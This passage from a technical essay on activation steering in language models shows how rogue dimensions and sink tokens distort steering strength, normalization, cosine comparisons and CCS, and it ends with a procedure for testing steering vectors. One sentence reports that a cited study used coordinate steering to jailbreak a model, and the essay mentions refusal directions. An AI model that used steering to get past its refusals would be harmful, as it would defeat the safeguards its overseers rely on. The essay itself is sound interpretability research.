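The planted confound was a topic, not a rogue coordinate, and the formula suggests that whether CCS would handle a rogue coordinate depends on $r$. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 in every concept and is uncorrelated with the rest, and each concept has 200 examples. The coordinate's entry in $A_t$ is about $(1-r)\times 10{,}000$, with a sampling error of roughly 1,000 when $r$ is near 1. With $r = 3$, the entry is around −20,000, and CCS discards the coordinate. With $r = 1$, the expected value is near zero, so the entry's sign depends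 on sampling error. About half the time the entry will be positive, usually in the hundreds and far above the entries of ordinary coordinates, and CCS will keep the coordinate and its noise in full.

Xenos and colleagues recommend $r = 1$ and $k = 32$ as defaults, and these settings beat all the rival methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. In a model with strong rogue dimensions, it would be safer to use a larger $r$ or deal with the noisy coordinates first. CCS also averages activations over all tokens of a prompt, so it needs the same precaution with the first token as mean-centering does.

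### Strength as a percentage of the norm

A fixed strength does not carry over between layers or models. The LessWrong post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* shows that the length of the residual stream grows with depth, and at different rates in different model families, so the same number can produce gibberish in one place and have no effect in another. Xenos and colleagues therefore define strength relative to the length of the vector being steered:

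$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. This is sensible, but $\lVert h\rVert$ may mostly measure one coordinate.

Suppose that 4,095 coordinates have a size of about 1 and one has a value of 200. The length of the whole vector is

$$\sqrt{4095 + 200^2} \approx 210$$

and the length of everything except the rogue coordinate is $\sqrt{4095} \approx 64$. Steering "at 10% of the norm" adds a vector of length 21. If it lies outside the rogue coordinate, that is a third of the length of everything else. In a model without the rogue coordinate, the same setting would add a vector of length 6.4. The two experiments would report the same strength although one applied more than three times the dose of the other.

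The remedy is to measure the length outside the set $K$ of rogue dimensions:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h_{-K}\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $h_{-K}$ is $h$ with the rogue coordinates set to zero. The vector $\hat v$ should then have length 1 outside $K$ as well, or a large rogue entry will again use up most of the dose.

Sink tokens need separate treatment. The two massive activations of LLaMA2-7B give the first token a length of about 2,970, so applying the relative rule at 10% to every position would add a steering vector of length 297 to that token. If ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the entire vector of an ordinary token is only about 32 long. The steering vector would therefore overwhelm whatever else the first token carries. Steering only the generated tokens, or explicitly skipping the sink tokens, avoids the problem.

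A stable overall norm does not rule any of this out. In the example above, doubling all 4,095 ordinary coordinates would raise the total length from 210 to 237, an increase of only 13%. That is similar to the variation of about 10–15% that the LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports as typical for activation lengths in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models.

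### Rescaling that looks like steering

A steering vector with a large entry in a rogue coordinate also changes all the other coordinates at the next normalization. The table continues the example with a vector that lies entirely along the rogue coordinate.

| Strength, as a share of the norm | Rogue coordinate | Length of the stream | Size of the other coordinates after RMSNorm, relative to no steering |
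|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 210 | 1.00 |
| +10% | 221 | 230 | 0.91 |
| +48% | 300 | 307 | 0.68 |
| −50% | 95 | 115 | 1.83 |
| −95% | 0 | 64 | 3.28 |

Raising the coordinate to 300 shrinks every other coordinate by about 32%, and canceling it enlarges them about 3.3 times. Such strengths are realistic, since Xenos and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The coordinate's new value may hardly reach the next block, because its normalization weight is often tiny, but the change in scale reaches every block that follows.

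A uniform change of scale can alter the text without introducing any concept. If the change persists to the final normalization and the rogue coordinate contributes little directly to the predictions, all the logits shrink by 32%. This is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.46, which makes the output more varied. Multiplying the logits by 3.3 is equivalent to lowering the temperature to about 0.3, which makes the output more predictable and often more repetitive. Either change could easily look like successful steering in an evaluation of creativity or confidence.

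Always choosing the most likely token removes the effect of this last rescaling, but not of the earlier ones. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If both come from steered tokens and the model does not apply a separate normalization to queries and keys, shrinking each by 32% cuts the score by more than half, so attention spreads over more tokens.

Uncentered vectors are especially likely to cause rescaling. The average activation over a set of stories contains the rogue coordinate's full value of 200, so adding half of that average raises the coordinate to 300. Part of the benefit Jorgensen and colleagues found from centering may have come from avoiding this rescaling, though their experiments do not separate that effect from the benefit of a cleaner direction.

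Directional ablation, which Pham and colleagues list among the most common steering methods, can cancel a rogue coordinate by accident. It removes a token's entire component along the steering vector:

$$h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

Suppose that $v$ has the noisy entries from before, 10 in the rogue coordinate and 2 in an informative one. At a token where the rogue coordinate is 200 and the informative one is 1, ablation changes them to about 7.5 and −37.5. Ablation is meant to erase a concept, but here it makes the informative coordinate about 37 times its usual size. The remaining coordinates come out of RMSNorm about 2.8 times as large as they would without ablation.

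All of these numbers follow from the formulas for RMSNorm and the interventions, and were not measured in a steering experiment. Qiu and colleagues showed that models rely on rogue dimensions for rescaling, which makes such side effects plausible, but how much these effects contribute to published steering results is unknown.

### Comparing steering vectors

Researchers often take a high cosine between two steering vectors as evidence that the concepts are related. Suppose that two vectors each have an entry of 10 in the same rogue coordinate, and that their remaining parts have length 5 and are at right angles. Their cosine is

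$$\frac{10\times 10 + 0}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.80$$

even though they have nothing in common outside that coordinate. If the rogue entries had opposite signs, the cosine would be −0.80 and the concepts would appear to be opposites.

Shared data makes such agreement likely. If two vectors are computed by subtracting activations on the same neutral prompts, any chance deviation in those activations enters both vectors. With equally many examples in every group, this alone produces a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in the two vectors. A shared format has a stronger effect, because a systematic difference in length or punctuation adds the same rogue entry to every vector the pipeline produces.

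The quickest check is to recompute the cosine without the rogue dimensions and compare the result with the usual random-deletion baseline. Another useful control is to swap each concept's "with" and "without" labels at random (within pairs for paired data), rebuild the vectors and compare them. High cosines between these shuffled vectors must come from shared noise, because the labels no longer identify the concepts. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any systematic format difference, so it can't reveal one, and the check without rogue dimensions is still necessary.

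A whitened cosine also removes the extra weight of rogue dimensions, but it has the data requirements described earlier. Small values need to be compared with a baseline here too. Zhu and colleagues report that the whitened cosine between their reasoning and refusal directions in Qwen2.5-3B falls from 0.471 at layer 0 to −0.231 at layer 30. Between layers 8 and 12, the values lie between 0.015 and −0.019. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the exact layer at which the sign changes means little.

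### What the studies of unreliable steering tested

Steering vectors that work on average often fail on individual examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-in-means vectors in Llama2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behavior and personality of an AI assistant, with 250 training and 500 test examples per dataset. Adding the vectors raised the preference for the intended answer on average but lowered it for about a third of all test examples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

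Two measurements on the training data predicted which datasets would steer well. One was the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final steering vector, which shows whether the differences point in a similar direction. The other was how well the two groups of activations separate along that vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behavior as one coherent direction.

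They also extracted vectors from prompts with added instructions or worked examples. Cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors performed about equally well. This may be because they share a useful component and differ in coordinates that hardly affect the answer. A noisy or format-dependent rogue coordinate could produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the prompts.

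Sampling noise in rogue coordinates is probably not the main cause of failure in this setup. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors changed greatly from one random sample to the next, but with 200 to 500, the cosine between them exceeded 0.99. If a noisy coordinate had dominated these vectors, its sign would have flipped between samples and the cosines would have stayed low. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar test in which, for most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The 500 pairs included the 150, so agreement with a fresh sample would be somewhat lower.

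A steering vector can be stable under resampling and still contain a systematic rogue component, because that component would appear in every sample. Massive activations are an unlikely source, since the main experiments recorded activations at the answer token, which is not normally an attention sink. Any remaining sink effect could still vary with the choice of answer.

The cosine between pairs is sensitive to rogue dimensions. Suppose that every pair differs by the same vector of length 5 in the ordinary coordinates and by a random +14 or −14 in a rogue one. Averaging over 250 pairs almost cancels the random part, so the steering vector is good. But the average cosine between a single pair's difference and that vector is only about 0.34, which would mark the dataset as incoherent. Braun and colleagues compare whole vectors, so they cannot detect this. Repeating their analysis without the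 rogue dimensions would take little compute.

Braun's thesis also compares the difference in means with linear discriminant analysis. In datasets where steering works badly, the two groups overlap along the difference in means, but linear discriminant analysis separates them completely. However, Braun fitted and tested the discriminant direction on the same 1,000 activations in a space with 4,096 coordinates, where a linear method can separate almost any labels. The result therefore doesn't show that high-variance coordinates spoil the difference in means, or that a method that accounts for variance avoids the problem.

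A small part of a steering vector can also do disproportionate harm. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the model's behavior curves as the steering vector changes in each direction, then removed the vector's component along the sharpest directions. The resulting vector had a cosine above 0.974 with the original and was less than 3% shorter in typical settings, but its curvature was up to 12 times lower. Steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behavior in every condition, for 53% to 100% of inputs. At a cosine of 0.974, the removed component can hold about 5% of the original vector's squared length, so two vectors that look nearly identical can behave differently. The sharp directions come from the model's response, not the size of its activations, and may or may not involve rogue dimensions.

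The closest thing to a direct test, however, suggests that masking large coordinates by default could make steering worse. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) steer only the coordinates with the largest activations for a given domain. They report that this works better than steering all coordinates, both for adapting a model to a domain and for jailbreaking it. They interpret the coordinates as detectors for things like quantities, symbols and technical terms. If this is right, masking every large coordinate would discard some of the most useful ones.

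The comparison does not establish how the effect arises, because changing a large coordinate can both convey information and rescale the others. It also does not test whether a steering vector still works without its rogue coordinates. Direct tests of this seem to be scarce, so it is worth running one on any important vector.

### A procedure for building and testing a steering vector

1. Build the vector from prompts that match in topic, length and format, with both versions of each pair on the same side of the training and test split. Leave sink tokens out of any average over tokens. About 200 pairs is a reasonable starting point, and building the vector again from separate halves of the data shows whether it is stable.

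2. List the vector's 20 largest coordinates, along with each one's share of the squared length, its standard error and its normal standard deviation at that layer. For paired data, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-pair differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Compare this list with the model's rogue dimensions.

3. Make a masked version, $v_{-K}$, by setting the rogue entries to zero. Also make a vector $v_K$ with only the rogue entries. The two add up to the original.

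4. Match the lengths outside the rogue dimensions. If the original is (10, 2) and the masked version is (0, 2), they should enter the model with the same multiplier. Scaling both to the same total length would give the masked version about five times the dose of the concept, and it could win for that reason alone. The vector $v_K$ should keep the size it has within the original.

5. Add random controls. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used Gaussian vectors of the same length as the real ones, which is a good test of whether any push of that size has the effect. But with 4,096 coordinates, such a vector of length 21 puts only about 0.33 into each, so it hardly touches the rogue dimensions. A stricter control keeps the original's rogue entries and replaces everything else with a random direction of the same length.

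6. Test each vector at several strengths and with both signs. Record the share of examples that move the wrong way as well as the average effect. Measure the divisor in the later RMSNorm layers with and without steering, since a large change is a direct sign of rescaling.

7. Measure fluency and relevance separately from the target behavior. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, Xenos and colleagues found that replies steered by a difference in means expressed the concept about as often at the end as at the start (50% and 51%), but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%. People should check some of the output as well. The language model that judged fluency in that study agreed only weakly with human raters on individual answers, with a rank correlation of 0.194, partly because the raters gave most answers the top score.

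8. Compare the results of the masked and rogue-only vectors:

| Masked vector | Rogue-only vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | No effect | The effect comes from ordinary coordinates, and the masked version is the better choice |
| No effect | Works | The effect comes from information in the rogue dimensions or from rescaling |
| Works | Works | Both parts contribute |
| No effect | No effect, but the full vector works | The parts depend on each other, for example because rescaling amplifies the concept |

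If the rogue-only vector works, one more experiment can test whether it works by carrying information or by rescaling the normalized activations. The experiment leaves the residual stream unchanged and multiplies the output of each later normalization, token by token, by the factor measured in step 6. If this reproduces the change in behavior, rescaling is enough to explain it. If not, the rogue dimensions probably carry information that later blocks use, and the steering vector should keep them.
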